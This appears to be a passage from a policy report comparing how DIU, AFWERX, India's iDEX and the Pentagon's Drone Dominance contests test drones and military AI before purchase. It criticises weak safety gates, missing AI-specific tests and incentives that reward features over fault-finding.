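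The security checks can be thorough. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Blue UAS Shift*, Colonel Dustin Thomas, who runs the list, names four main concerns: foreign ownership, basic cybersecurity, the supply chain and a physical teardown to see what is inside. *Beyond the Checkbox*, from the same publication, reports that assessors have found counterfeit parts and chips with their markings or contents wiped. One company, Phoenix LiDAR Systems, learned that a module from an allied country contained a smaller Chinese part that the supplier's documents did not list. The assessors returned the company's laser sensor in too many pieces to be worth rebuilding.

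The four concerns do not include whether the drone flies reliably or arms a warhead safely, but some users treat the list as though it covered flight safety too. *Blue List makes waves in the Pacific* (Kaneshiro, 2026) reports that when DCMA staff visited Hawaii in July 2026 and asked the controllers of a military range how they approve flights, they were told, "If it's on the Blue List, I let them fly it." DCMA presented the story as evidence that the list works as a common standard. This is one anecdote, and the range may have other safety rules. Still, if officers elsewhere do the same, a drone could be allowed to fly in a crowded training area because its circuit boards came from approved countries.

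The approval may also cover less than a buyer assumes. Phoenix's president, Rob Dannenberg, points out that a unit can attach an unexamined sensor to an approved aircraft, and that suppliers change parts after a review. Similarly, fitting an unlisted warhead to a listed airframe creates a new weapon, and the airframe's listing does not establish that the two are safe together.

### The Orchestrator challenge

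The third DIU format tests software that commands other machines. In January 2026, DIU, the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group announced the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with up to $100 million in awards. An orchestrator turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Firms had less than two weeks to enter before the 25 January deadline.

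Of the three formats, this one makes testing most clearly compulsory. The work proceeds in short stages, or "sprints", of increasing difficulty. Only firms that complete one sprint can enter the next, so none can join after the first. DIU (2026) promises that those who perform well will move "immediately into follow-on contracts". As firms drop out, testers can spend more effort on each remaining product, which makes good use of scarce range time. But if only one firm is left by the final sprint, officials will find it hard to fail that firm because they would end up with nothing.

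The announcement sets no pass marks, but in it Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the autonomous warfare group, says he wants the human to keep a "clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Testers could measure this by pausing an exercise and asking the commander where each vehicle is going and what it will do next. Without such a measure, an orchestrator could pass by completing its missions even if the commander had lost track of what the vehicles were doing.

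At the time of the announcement, Emil Michael was both acting director of DIU and Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The under secretary's office oversees developmental testing, so the same official was responsible for promoting the products and supervising some of their tests, which also raises a question about the independence of those tests.

### AFWERX's awards

AFWERX makes its small-business research awards in two main ways. Under a specific topic, the Air Force describes a problem and firms propose solutions. Under an open topic, a firm proposes its own technology and looks for an Air Force or Space Force unit that wants it.

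Phase I awards are small. In one call, the Department of the Air Force (2023) offered at most $75,000 for three months' work and accepted technical proposals of up to 25 slides. A firm could hardly run a serious trial with that money, and AFWERX does not need one to decide whether an idea deserves more research.

Support from a customer becomes important for a Phase II award. In AFWERX's 2025 *Open Topic Government Engagement Memorandum*, a unit confirms its "interest and commitment" to a firm's proposal. The unit signs before the firm has done the Phase II work, so the memorandum is evidence that somebody wants the product, not that it works. The customer also has some responsibility for planning tests. AFWERX's sample *Customer Memorandum* for Phase II proposals requires the unit to determine before the award whether the contract needs special clauses, for example because the firm will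 test with government equipment, staff or facilities.

Successful firms can seek larger awards to move from prototype towards production. Tactical Funding Increases (TACFI) have provided up to about $1.9 million in small-business funds, and Strategic Funding Increases (STRATFI) between $3 million and $15 million. Both require matching money from military customers, private investors or both. Matching funds are more persuasive than a letter because the backer is risking money. But a private investor may be counting on commercial sales, and may not ask how the product performs under jamming or when carried in a soldier's rucksack.

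In Phase III, the customer buys the product or funds its further development with money from outside the small-business programme. Officials can award a Phase III contract without another competition if the work derives from, extends or completes the earlier research. Unlike a DIU production award, the contract does not require a written finding that the prototype succeeded. A firm could therefore move from a Phase I study to a Phase III contract, and the customer would have to ensure that the product was properly tested in between.

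The programme's legal authority lapsed from 1 October 2025 to April 2026, but this did not cancel existing awards. AFWERX paused only new activity, according to a notice on its *Autonomy Prime* page.

### AFWERX's safety paperwork

In its 2022 call X22.4, AFWERX set two explicit safety requirements that are missing from DIU's standing call. Firms delivering hardware or software to the government had to include a preliminary hazard list, which is an early list of the ways a product could cause harm, and had to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Firms also had to complete a government safety review and send AFWERX the documents before using government equipment in a test.

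For fiscal year 2026, AFWERX has firms fill in a *Regulatory Compliance Initial Safety Assessment*, in which they describe what they will deliver, who will do the work and whether they will use government equipment. A version for call 26.BZ also covers where any flights will happen and whether the Air Force Research Laboratory will lead the testing. Firms can answer many of these questions with "unknown at this time", which is understandable for a product that does not exist yet. Officials would then have to revisit those answers before the first flight.

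The form helps sort proposals but cannot replace a hazard list. For instance, a firm might report that it will fly outdoors on a military range with its own equipment without mentioning that its battery can catch fire after a hard landing. The form's purpose is partly administrative, since AFWERX tells firms that careful answers will reduce delays in awarding the contract. The 2022 requirement for a hazard list may no longer apply to new awards, so a customer should ask for a list if the contract does not include one.

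### Autonomy Prime and its fly-offs

Autonomy Prime, the part of AFWERX that most resembles a testing organisation, set up a proving ground for autonomous aircraft at Duke Field in Florida, about ten miles north of Eglin Air Force Base. The field lies in restricted airspace, which keeps other aircraft away from experimental ones. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the first developer tested there for a week in October 2023.

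The programme holds competitions called fly-offs. For the first, AFWERX asked for ways to navigate small drones without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. Firms could use cameras, motion sensors, the earth's magnetic field, the position of the sun or other methods. AFWERX received more than 50 proposals.

Testers treat each navigation system as a "black box": they measure how close its calculated position is to the drone's true location, without needing to know how it was calculated. They can therefore test a camera and a magnetic sensor with the same procedure and compare the errors directly. Firms also receive official Air Force test reports, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight*. Such a report is much better evidence than a customer's letter because a later buyer can check whether the test conditions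 match the intended use.

Black-box testing makes it hard to predict where an AI system will fail, because the tester cannot examine its training data. A drone that navigates by comparing camera images with a stored map, for example, might perform very well over the fields and runways around Duke Field but get lost over snow or open sea. The fly-off can rank systems at one site, but a buyer who plans to use the winner elsewhere needs flights over other terrain or access to the model and its data.

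### Demand and safety evidence

DIU and AFWERX give firms different incentives. A firm in a DIU project is working towards a production decision by a military customer, so it has reason to produce whatever evidence that customer wants, such as results from a test flight in fog. An AFWERX firm has to keep finding supporters, first a unit to sign its letter and later somebody to match its funds. It therefore has reason to show that many people want the product, and an impressive demonstration may do that better than a careful trial.

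DIU's approach is therefore more likely to produce evidence of military performance. It will produce evidence of safety only if the customer demands it, and a customer in a hurry may not do so. AFWERX's matching funds and letters provide almost no safety evidence, because a supporter can want a drone without knowing how its battery fails. The clearest source of safety evidence in either organisation was the pair of requirements in AFWERX's 2022 call, including the hazard list, which firms had to meet whether or not a customer asked.

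DIU could easily adopt the same rule by requiring a hazard list with every delivered prototype. A list is only the start of a safety analysis, but it would give the customer's engineers something to check before troops handled the product. The rule on safety reviews would need to be broader than AFWERX's, which applied only to tests with government equipment. A company flying its own drone with its own pilots could have finished all its tests without a review, and the troops who received the drone might then have been the first government employees to face an undiscovered hazard.

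## How India's iDEX tests the products it funds

Of the three organisations, iDEX has the clearest compulsory test. An Indian armed service normally puts an iDEX-funded prototype through formal trials before buying the product. These trials cover hardware well, but officials generally accept software on the manufacturer's declaration. There is little sign that iDEX projects use India's framework for evaluating military AI.

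### From problem statement to prototype

India's Ministry of Defence launched the 14th Defence India Startup Challenge (DISC 14) on 19 March 2026, according to Machinist (2026). The Defence Innovation Organisation's *DISC 14 Problem Statements* lists 82 problems, of which the Army posted 26, the Air Force 25, the Navy 24 and the Coast Guard 7. Applicants had until 4 May to enter, according to iDEX's *DISC 14* (2026).

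The Defence Innovation Organisation, a body under the ministry, manages iDEX's grants and contracts, while the armed services define the problems and run the trials. Officials explained the process to small firms at a workshop on 11 and 12 June 2026, held by India's joint defence staff and the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS), a military think tank. CENJOWS published the record as *Demystifying Defence Procurement, iDEX, TPCR & Testing Procedures for MSMEs and Start-ups* (2026).

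Suppose the Army wants a small drone to find vehicles in the mountains, and a start-up proposes one that uses AI to recognise them in camera images. The firm first submits a short summary. The Army Design Bureau, which links the Army with industry, reviews it with the branch that would use the drone, and a high-powered committee makes the final choice. A typical challenge now attracts 50 to 60 proposals, and some attract more than 200. The officials described no trial of working products at this stage, which makes sense because the grant pays the firm to build one.

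A DISC grant is at most 1.5 crore rupees (15 million rupees, or somewhat over $150,000). The firm contributes about half the project's cost, so a project with the largest grant has a budget of about 3 crore rupees. iDEX pays the grant in instalments as the firm reaches milestones that a selection committee has set. Over six stages, the work progresses from checking the basic technology to a laboratory prototype, a complete prototype, certification and finally user trials, which the sponsoring service runs before deciding whether to buy.

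A Project Facilitation Team connects the firm with the service throughout the project. From the start, it includes specialists in quality assurance, maintenance and logistics. The team helps refine the problem statement, arranges meetings with users, develops the trial methods and supervises the tests. It also helps evaluate the cost when the service is ready to buy.

GAO also wants testers involved this early in American programmes. But the same people may help a firm for years and then help to design its final trial, and they may want the project to succeed. A reviewer should therefore check that some of the people who score the trial had no part in developing the product.

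### The trials before purchase

Indian defence purchases normally involve both technical trials and user trials. In technical trials, specialists check the product against its specification. For the mountain drone, they would test whether its motors interfere with nearby radios, how well it withstands cold, dust and vibration, and how easily a mechanic can replace its parts. In user trials, troops judge whether the drone suits the job. An iDEX prototype goes through a "single-stage composite trial", which combines the two. Passing it is the main step from development to purchase.

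Several organisations share the testing. The Directorate General of Quality Assurance (DGQA) evaluates and certifies the equipment, while the service runs the user trials. The Army's 22 Maintainability Advisory Groups, each specialising in one kind of equipment, judge whether troops could keep a product working. Colonel Amit Ranjan, who spoke for the Army's engineering branch, described designs that had to be largely dismantled for routine maintenance. A separate authority certifies the airworthiness of military aircraft, including uncrewed ones. A typical flight-test programme takes 12 to 36 months.

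Officials can reduce the burden in several ways:

- *Certificates.* DGQA accepts results from accredited private laboratories if the test method is within the laboratory's accreditation.
- *Repeat trials.* If a product fails on particular points, the service can order a "confirmatory trial" that concentrates on them. This saves time, but testers should also repeat some of the earlier tests in case the repair has caused a new fault.
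- *Postponed requirements.* In procurement trials generally, the product must meet some essential requirements (type A) during the trial, but the firm may prove others (type B) later under the contract.
- *Spiral development.* The service can buy a small pilot quantity before the product meets every performance target, and the firm improves later versions using what troops learn.

Spiral development suits technology that changes quickly. If the mountain drone flies for 35 minutes instead of the required 40, troops can still learn a lot from using it. The same leniency would be dangerous for a fuze or an emergency stop, so the service should postpone only performance requirements.

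Firms pay part of the cost of testing. The Army gives innovators access to ranges, equipment and technical advice, and the grant covers about half of the project's cost. But firms complained that certification and repeated trials were often too expensive, according to CENJOWS's *Policy Recommendations Report*. A start-up that fails a radio interference test has to pay its engineers while it redesigns the electronics and waits for another laboratory slot.

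### The 2020 procedure and its delayed successor

The Defence Acquisition Procedure 2020 (DAP 2020) is still the main rulebook for these purchases. In February 2026, the ministry invited comments on a draft replacement, DAP 2026. The notice, reproduced in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Inviting comments on the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP) 2026* (2026), says the draft will replace DAP 2020 only once approved. Outlook Business' *Decoding the Draft Defence Acquisition Policy* gave 1 April as the expected date for the change. At the June workshop, however, the head of CENJOWS said the ministry was still finalising the text. On 10 November, Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) still described DAP 2020 as the governing procurement procedure.

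The draft's most important proposal is a two-stage trial, in which the service tests the essential requirements before signing a contract and the rest afterwards. The draft would also let the service hold trials in only one type of terrain. The services could choose how to carry out quality-assurance trials, according to the law firm JSA (2026). The state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) reported that subject experts would help oversee trials and that every firm that passed would receive compensation. Projects under iDEX and Make, a related development scheme, would get five years of assured orders.

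Two-stage trials could help a small firm that cannot wait years for its first contract. They also weaken the buyer's position, as an early production order does at DIU, so the contract would need to let the service refuse delivery if the product failed the second stage.

Testing in one terrain is harder to defend for equipment that has to work across India. Major General Rohit Gupta, a retired officer, told the workshop about a drone that looked very capable on paper but repeatedly failed at launch in a high-altitude trial. The manufacturer had not properly allowed for the conditions. The drone might have passed a trial on the plains. Single-terrain trials make sense only if the service intends to use the product in one kind of terrain, or will finish testing it in other terrains before troops there receive it.

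Compensation would make trials fairer to small firms, but they would receive it only after spending the money, and firms that failed would receive nothing. A start-up with little cash might therefore still be unable to enter.

### The larger ADITI grants

ADITI, iDEX's scheme for more ambitious technology, offers up to 25 crore rupees (between $2.5 million and $3 million), nearly 17 times the DISC maximum. The fourth edition, which the ministry launched alongside DISC 14, has 25 problem statements, according to iDEX's *ADITI 4* (2026). Each has an entry for testing and certification, but some entries are much more detailed than others, as five of the Army's problems in the Defence Innovation Organisation's *ADITI 4.0 Problem Statements* show.

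| Project | Testing entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomous T-72 tank | Bench tests of controls and sensors, autonomous runs at low and high speed, emergency stop, loss of communications, resilience of the radio network |
| Supersonic loitering munition | Ground, engine and environmental tests, software and cybersecurity checks, sensor tests against countermeasures, attack flights, warhead and fuze safety, user trials |
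| 125 mm anti-tank ammunition | A military standard, DGQA's technical evaluation and certificates from accredited laboratories |
| Guided 155 mm artillery shell | "To be ascertained later" |
| Cognitive electronic warfare system | Unspecified tests from accredited agencies and standard environmental tests |

The loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before diving onto a target, has the most complete test plan. But the firm must deliver only three prototypes, so unless it builds more, testers will have as few complete attacks to judge as in Project G.I.

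The tank's entry sensibly covers what happens when communications fail, since a vehicle weighing tens of tonnes must behave predictably when its operator can no longer reach it. But the entry contains no pass marks, and none of its tests are specifically about people in the vehicle's path, which would matter a great deal when the tank drives alongside infantry.

The Army already has an accuracy target for the artillery shell, which is that half the rounds should land within 10 metres of the aim point. It also estimates that it needs about 25,000 guided rounds. The Army could still write a good test plan later, but firms have to estimate their costs without knowing how many shells they must fire in tests or how they must prove the fuze safe.

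The electronic warfare system is the most worrying case because it depends most on AI. It would use machine learning to identify unfamiliar radio signals and choose how to jam them, and the problem statement describes it adjusting its transmissions as it learns about new threats. Testers would therefore need to check whether it ever jams friendly radios and how its behaviour changes as it learns. But the testing entry begins "List of testing required from accredited agencies", which looks like an instruction left over from a blank form. The entry for the project's outcome also begins with an instruction to specify the product.

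### Software and the ETAI framework

A participant at the June workshop asked how the military evaluates software products. The panel answered that officials generally assess software inside defence equipment through certificates and declarations of conformity from the manufacturer. Specialised facilities may examine it more closely if there are concerns about security, performance or its ability to work with other systems.

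That approach can work for a simple controller but is much weaker for a learned model. The start-up with the mountain drone could test its software on its own photographs from the plains and honestly declare that the software recognises vehicles. Officials might have no concerns until the drone mistook a snow-covered boulder for a truck. User trials could reveal the problem, but only if they took place in snow and included enough boulders. DOT&E's rule on hidden test data would help catch such mistakes.

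Wing Commander Vivek Chaturvedi, an airworthiness official, told the workshop that traditional certification was designed for systems that behave predictably. He said that Indian authorities were developing new methods for AI and encouraged firms to contact them early.

In October 2024, India's Chief of Defence Staff launched a general framework for evaluating the armed forces' AI systems, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). Its criteria are based on five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Accompanying guidelines recommend ways to meet the criteria.

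How much each principle matters depends on the product. For the mountain drone, reliability would include recognising vehicles in snow, and security would include resisting attempts to deceive the camera. Privacy and fairness matter more for another ADITI project, in which the Air Force wants AI to analyse public information and monitor social media. Such a system could collect personal information about ordinary people or wrongly flag speakers of a particular language as suspicious.

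ETAI is guidance, not a law or part of the original DAP 2020, which is four years older. A firm would have to follow it only if a contract, specification or trial order required it. There is little evidence that iDEX requires this. ETAI does not appear in the testing entries for the autonomous tank and the electronic warfare system, or in the record of the workshop's session on testing and certification. CENJOWS still recommended creating specialised test frameworks for AI and autonomous systems more than a year and a half after ETAI's launch.

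Individual contracts could contain requirements that the problem statements leave out. Even so, a service that wants to apply ETAI should put it in the problem statement, so that firms can collect suitable data and budget for testing in their proposals. The service should also turn ETAI's principles into measurable requirements, such as the share of vehicles that the drone must find in snow.

### How many products the services buy

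By the end of 2024, iDEX had launched more than 500 challenges and signed more than 400 development contracts, according to iDEX's *A Runway for Innovations*. The services had cleared more than 40 prototypes for procurement and signed 31 purchase contracts worth about 1,567 crore rupees. The average purchase contract was worth about 50 crore rupees, more than 30 times the largest DISC grant.

The 31 purchases are under 8% of the development contracts, but this share understates iDEX's success because many projects were still young. iDEX signed its 100th contract in 2022 and its 400th in 2024. When a participant at the June 2026 workshop asked about procurement orders, Vivek Virmani, a senior iDEX official, said that about 15% of projects had "converted into successful outcomes" and that many others were in trials or awaiting purchase. He did not make clear whether all of the 15% had led to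 orders.

DIU's share of about 14% looks similar, but the two organisations fund different work. iDEX's totals omit the number of prototypes that failed user trials, so a reviewer cannot tell from them whether the trials reject weak products. If almost every prototype passed, the firms might be excellent or the trials might be too easy.

Outside iDEX, the Army can examine products more quickly through "no cost, no commitment" demonstrations. A firm brings its product at its own expense, and troops compare the product's performance with the firm's claims rather than with the Army's approved requirements, which are used in procurement trials. Over about 18 months, the Army held roughly 200 demonstrations of 135 products and recommended nearly half of them. It has bought around 50 recommended products since 2024, some through emergency procurement.

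These demonstrations help the Army discover technology it had not thought to request. They are weaker evidence for a purchase because the firm chooses which claims to make. A drone could meet a company's promise of fair-weather flight and still be useless in the monsoon. The Army has started to use designated units in the mountains, desert and plains, which should make the results more consistent.

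### What firms and officers say about delays

Officers at the workshop blamed many delays on poor preparation by firms. Major General Bimalendu Mohapatra of DGQA said that otherwise capable products often fail because of minor faults in shielding against electromagnetic interference. Incomplete test reports and missing certificates also delay products that work. Brigadier Navneet Tanwar, who explained the trial process, said that firms in iDEX concentrate on their technology and neglect quality assurance, interference and maintenance until the final trials.

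CENJOWS recorded firms' complaints about limited access to laboratories and ranges, high testing costs and repeated evaluations. Some firms also waited a long time for a decision after their prototypes had passed, and faster testing would not shorten that delay.

Lieutenant Colonel Mohit, an Army specialist in electromagnetic testing, agreed that accredited facilities are scarce, queues are long and certification is expensive. He also said that firms treat interference as something to check at the end. A design error that an engineer could have corrected in an afternoon can then delay the product by months, because the firm has to redesign it and rejoin the queue. iDEX could reduce this delay by requiring a basic interference test before an early grant payment, while the prototype is still on the laboratory bench.

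The Army is trying to shorten trials by removing duplicate tests, running others in parallel and accepting recognised certificates. These changes seem low-risk if the certificates cover the same version of the product. Gupta warned against going further and weakening user trials to save time, and his failed mountain drone is a good reason to agree.

### DIU, AFWERX and iDEX compared

iDEX's normal process guarantees a buyer more evidence than DIU's or AFWERX's, although a well-written DIU agreement could demand harder tests than an Indian service does. For AI, all three depend heavily on what officials write into each project. The table covers the organisations' own practices, and the Pentagon's general testing rules apply to American purchases in addition.

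| | DIU | AFWERX | iDEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Prototype agreement, or prizes in some challenges | Small-business research awards, then larger awards with matching funds | Milestone grant for about half the project's cost |
| First compulsory test | Set by each agreement or challenge | No standard test | Checks at grant milestones, then the composite trial |
| Who runs trials | Project officials and military partners, such as Marines in Project G.I. | Mostly the firm and its Air Force customer, with Air Force testers at fly-offs | The sponsoring service, with quality and maintenance specialists |
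| AI-specific checks | Guidelines from 2021, which the 2026 call does not require | No standard check | ETAI guidance exists, with little sign that contracts require it |
| Red-teaming | No standard requirement, though Project G.I. included a mission under heavy jamming | No standard requirement | No standard requirement, though some ADITI projects list cybersecurity or countermeasure tests |
| Route to a production order | Follow-on contract without another competition, after officials declare the prototype successful | Phase III contract without another competition or a formal finding of success | Purchase after the composite trial and a cost evaluation, sometimes starting with a pilot order |

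## Setting entry gates and scores: the Drone Dominance contests

The contest rules of the Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program largely determine which tests a drone faces before troops receive it by the thousand. DIU runs the programme with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. It has four phases, each with a live contest called a Gauntlet. Gauntlet I took place in February and March 2026, and Gauntlet II followed that summer.

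The organisers can make any requirement an entry gate or a scored attribute. A drone must pass every gate to compete or win an order. Scored attributes affect only the drone's rank, so a firm can offset a poor result on one with a good result on another.

### Gauntlet I

Military operators had two hours of training before flying each drone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. In the long-range mission, they tried to fly 10 kilometres and hit a target. In the urban mission, they attacked targets in a built-up area, which included steering a drone one room deep into a building. Firms could also enter an optional test with live warheads for bonus points, but their own pilots flew it instead of the military operators.

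Accounts differ on how hard the conditions were. Autonomy Global reported that Travis Metz, who leads the programme, described urban missions by day and night. Inside Unmanned Systems wrote that the organisers explicitly left out night operations and counter-drone defences. The course was still difficult. Pine trees weakened the radio signals, and officials later said only 24% of the drones had reached 10 kilometres.

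The organisers combined the results into a score from 0 to 100. Skycutter, a British firm working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, came first with 99.3, ahead of the Californian start-up Neros with 87.5. The firms in sixth to eleventh place all scored between 70 and 72.9. Order sizes depended on rank, so a slightly lower score could mean a smaller order. Nokturnal AI scored 70.3 and received an order for 1,840 drones, while Ascent AeroSystems scored 70.1 and received one for 1,600, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. At the price limit of $5,000 per drone, the extra 240 drones were worth $1.2 million.

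Before the contest, the Pentagon told firms that scoring would depend mainly on the long-range and urban strikes, DefenseScoop reported. Afterwards it published the scoring method with the leaderboard, according to DroneXL (2026). Press accounts list the two strike missions, the soldiers' opinions and the firm's production capacity as the four components. They report a separate ranking for each, but no weights.

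The total is easy to misread without the weights. Skycutter's 99.3 cannot simply be a success rate, because the firm came third in the soldiers' evaluation and second in the urban mission, and its factory capacity also counted. Those rankings cast doubt on DroneXL's suggestion that the score meant either almost flawless flying or a scoring system that strongly favoured the operators' experience. Five other firms ranked between fourth and ninth in urban strike and won no order. They may have lost points on range or production, which would matter less to a unit that only wanted a drone for clearing buildings.

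### Gauntlet II

The second contest was larger and harder. It also had separate rankings for long-range strike and close-quarters attack, so firms no longer needed one drone that was good at both.

| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
| How firms got in | Selection on paper | A flying qualifier, then delivery of 120 drones |
| Finalists | About 25 firms | 19 firms with 23 drones |
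| Sorties | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operator training | Two hours | About three days, under the published plan |
| Long-range distance | 10 km | 5 to 20 km, under the published plan |
| Interference | No deliberate jamming reported | Scenarios with degraded radio and satellite navigation |
| Winners | 11 firms | Five places in each mission, shared by nine firms |
| Drones | 30,000 planned | About 60,000 planned |

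All 11 drones in the long-range contest reached 15 kilometres, according to officials quoted by Harper. Perennial Autonomy, a company linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won that contest. Neros won the close-quarters contest and came third at long range. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial.

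The Pentagon has since invited firms to compete in Phase III, in which it plans to buy about 60,000 more drones for $450 million. It also added a contest for reusable bomber drones, Gauntlet 2.5, and then moved it from October to November 2026, according to DroneLife.

### The four stages of Phase II

The organisers set out the rules for the second round in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program*. S2MARTS is the Navy-run contracting arrangement through which the Pentagon places the orders. Firms had to get through four stages:

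- *Application.* Firms sent photographs, a list of parts, safety paperwork for the training payload and a video of the payload arming and returning to safe. Officials checked that each firm was eligible and its application complete, without judging the quality of the drone.
- *Qualifier.* Firms paid their own costs, used their own pilots and brought at least 20 drones per system. In June, 49 firms flew 79 systems at Camp Grayling, Michigan, according to the Department of War. The organisers planned to keep about ten firms for each mission.
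- *Production and delivery test.* Each remaining firm received a paid order for 120 drones, due at least two weeks before the Gauntlet.
- *Gauntlet II.* Soldiers flew the drones in scenarios that the firms had not seen in full. About five firms in each mission would win orders for at least 4,000 drones.

The organisers encouraged firms to improve their drones between the qualifier and the Gauntlet. This helps firms correct faults quickly, but the request does not require altered drones to pass the flight gate again, so a software change in July could undo something that officials had checked in June.

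### Gates and scored attributes

The table sorts the main requirements in the Phase II request. "Optional" marks features that the organisers said could be an advantage but were not required.

| Demand | Status | How the organisers judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and stable flight | Gate | Demonstration at the qualifier |
| Training payload with a safe/arm display | Gate | Demonstration at the qualifier |
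| Wireless command link | Gate | Pilots fly fibre-optic drones with and without the cable |
| Origin of parts | Gate, and part of the final evaluation | List of parts and official checks |
| Flying 10 km, or entering a building through a window and reaching the next room | Gate | Demonstration at the qualifier |
| Delivery of 120 drones on time | Gate | Delivery date |
| Safety approval for the live payload, or a waiver | Gate | Joint weapon safety review |
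| Strike accuracy, speed and operator workload | Scored | Gauntlet scenarios |
| Ease of use and carrying | Scored | Soldiers' feedback |
| Production capacity | Scored | Surveys, interviews and factory visits |
| More than one munitions supplier | Scored | Payloads fitted to the drone |
| Target recognition or target lock | Optional | May raise the rank |
| One operator controlling several drones | Optional | May raise the rank |
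| Continuing after the link is cut | Optional | May raise the rank |

The request also contains broader objectives, such as operating in all weather and hitting several moving targets in quick succession. The Pentagon reserves the right to make an award to a firm that does not meet them all, so they are not gates.

The safety gates are quite loose. The organisers do not specify how many flights a drone must complete to demonstrate "safe and stable flight", and they set no limit on faults. The request's wording is also firmer about performance than about safety. A firm whose drone missed the minimum distance "will be dismissed", while one that failed another gate "may be immediately dismissed". The written rule therefore lets officials decide whether to ground a drone that is flying erratically, though they would surely do so.

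The organisers expect drones with the optional advanced features to beat those that a pilot must steer by hand. Metz said that many successful attacks in Gauntlet I had relied on some form of automated guidance in the final approach, and Neros states that its winning Archer AI can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. Firms therefore have a strong reason to add AI, although no gate covers the ways it could fail.

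The paperwork has the same imbalance. Firms must account for where their motors and batteries come from, but they do not have to attach the training data or trained models that DOT&E's manual on AI tells testers to obtain. Officials could still ask for these later, but they would have less bargaining power then.

### Wrong targets and lost links

A drone with automated guidance could attack the wrong object because its software or operator mistook that object for the target. It could also attack without orders, or leave its operator unable to direct or stop it. The Phase II request lists no test for any of these failures.

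The closest reference to distinguishing enemies from friendly forces or civilians is a line about the long-range scenarios, in which operators must "correctly identify and track enemy assets". The soldiers who designed the scenarios may have included friendly vehicles or civilians, and the judges may have deducted points for hitting them. But the organisers did not promise such decoys, and the published criteria do not include wrong strikes. For close quarters, the request mentions only clearing buildings, acquiring targets and engaging them, even though a drone is most likely to encounter its own side's soldiers or sheltering civilians in a building under attack.

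Two of the gates help a little. The safe-and-arm device prevents the warhead from going off before certain conditions are met, which reduces the danger to the operator, but it does not help if a correctly armed drone dives at the wrong target. The flight gate may catch a drone that veers off course during the qualifier, but the organisers do not require testers to cut the link deliberately and see how the drone responds.

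The request gives credit to a drone that continues its mission after losing its link. Without this ability, an enemy could stop attacks by jamming the link. But suppose an operator selects an enemy truck 12 kilometres away, the link fails, and a friendly vehicle passes in front. If the drone's lock jumps to the friendly vehicle, the operator can no longer call off the attack. A good test would check that the drone hits the selected truck and that it breaks off if it loses sight of the truck, but the request does not mention breaking off.

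Phase III may be stricter. The organisers released its request on 28 September 2026. The summary in *Drone Dominance*, a page from NSTXL, the consortium that handles applications, describes more complex missions and a live flight evaluation but no test for wrong targets or loss of control. However, two of the accompanying papers cover a software safety programme for armed drones and the data that firms must supply for a safety review. Their titles suggest that the organisers now want more evidence about software. A reviewer should check whether a firm can fail on that evidence or only has to submit it.

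The bomber contest has more gates, but those that Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition* describes also concern performance. Officials automatically disqualify a drone that cannot meet the minimum range and payload or cannot carry more than one warhead.

### How much each place is worth

In Phase II, the Pentagon fixed the price of a long-range drone at $4,500 and based the size of each order on rank. At least 60% of the drones must come with an arming device and payload, and the Pentagon pays another $3,250 for each complete set.

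| Long-range rank | Drones | Payment for drones | With the minimum munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8,000 | $36.0 million | $51.6 million |
| 2nd | 7,000 | $31.5 million | $45.2 million |
| 3rd | 6,000 | $27.0 million | $38.7 million |
| 4th | 5,000 | $22.5 million | $32.3 million |
| 5th | 4,000 | $18.0 million | $25.8 million |
| 6th | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Close-quarters drones cost $3,500 each, with the same order sizes. An industry briefing covered in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* gave prices $1,000 higher for both types of drone and only three winners in the close-quarters category. Firms competed under the request's figures, and the orders that followed match them. Neros's 14,000 drones include 8,000 for its first place and 6,000 for its third.

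Moving up one place within the top five is worth $4.5 million before munitions are counted, while moving from sixth to fifth is worth $18 million. The pressure is therefore greatest on firms near the cut-off, which are also the most likely to be choosing between adding another feature and doing more fault-finding.

Suppose such a firm has a month left and one team of engineers. The team could improve the drone's target lock, which would raise its chance of fifth place from 40% to 50% and add $1.8 million in expected sales. Or it could make the drone break off its attack when it loses the target. Unless a hidden scenario tests for this, the work adds nothing to the firm's score, and could lower it if the drone sometimes breaks off an attack that would have succeeded. The managers may choose the safer drone anyway, out of conscience or concern for the firm's reputation, but the contest gives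 them no financial reason to.

### Late drones and unsafe drones

Under the Phase II rules, a firm that delivered its 120 test drones late would leave the contest and lose the payment for them. A winner that delivers its main order between five and eight months after the order date loses 20% of the price. For a fifth-placed long-range firm whose whole order is late, that penalty would be $3.6 million, excluding munitions. After eight months, the Pentagon may cancel any drones not yet delivered. The rules on banned parts are harsher, since the Pentagon can reject the delivery and refuse to pay for it.

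The request has no comparable penalty for a safety defect. It does not specify what a firm owes if its drones prove dangerous after delivery, or who would pay to recall them, though the individual agreements may. The Pentagon has some protection before it accepts a drone, because the Phase I notice offered fixed prices only for acceptable units, according to the summary in SamSearch's *DRONE DOMINANCE PROGRAM PHASE I* (2025).

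*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that after Gauntlet I, firms had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker by 25 August 2026. The 22,320 total is well below the 30,000 that officials had announced. Only three of the 11 firms had finished their deliveries. Roblin blames the delays on a shortage of parts that comply with the ban on Chinese components. Neros, the first to finish, received a bonus order for 2,000 drones, worth up to $10 million at the Phase I price limit.

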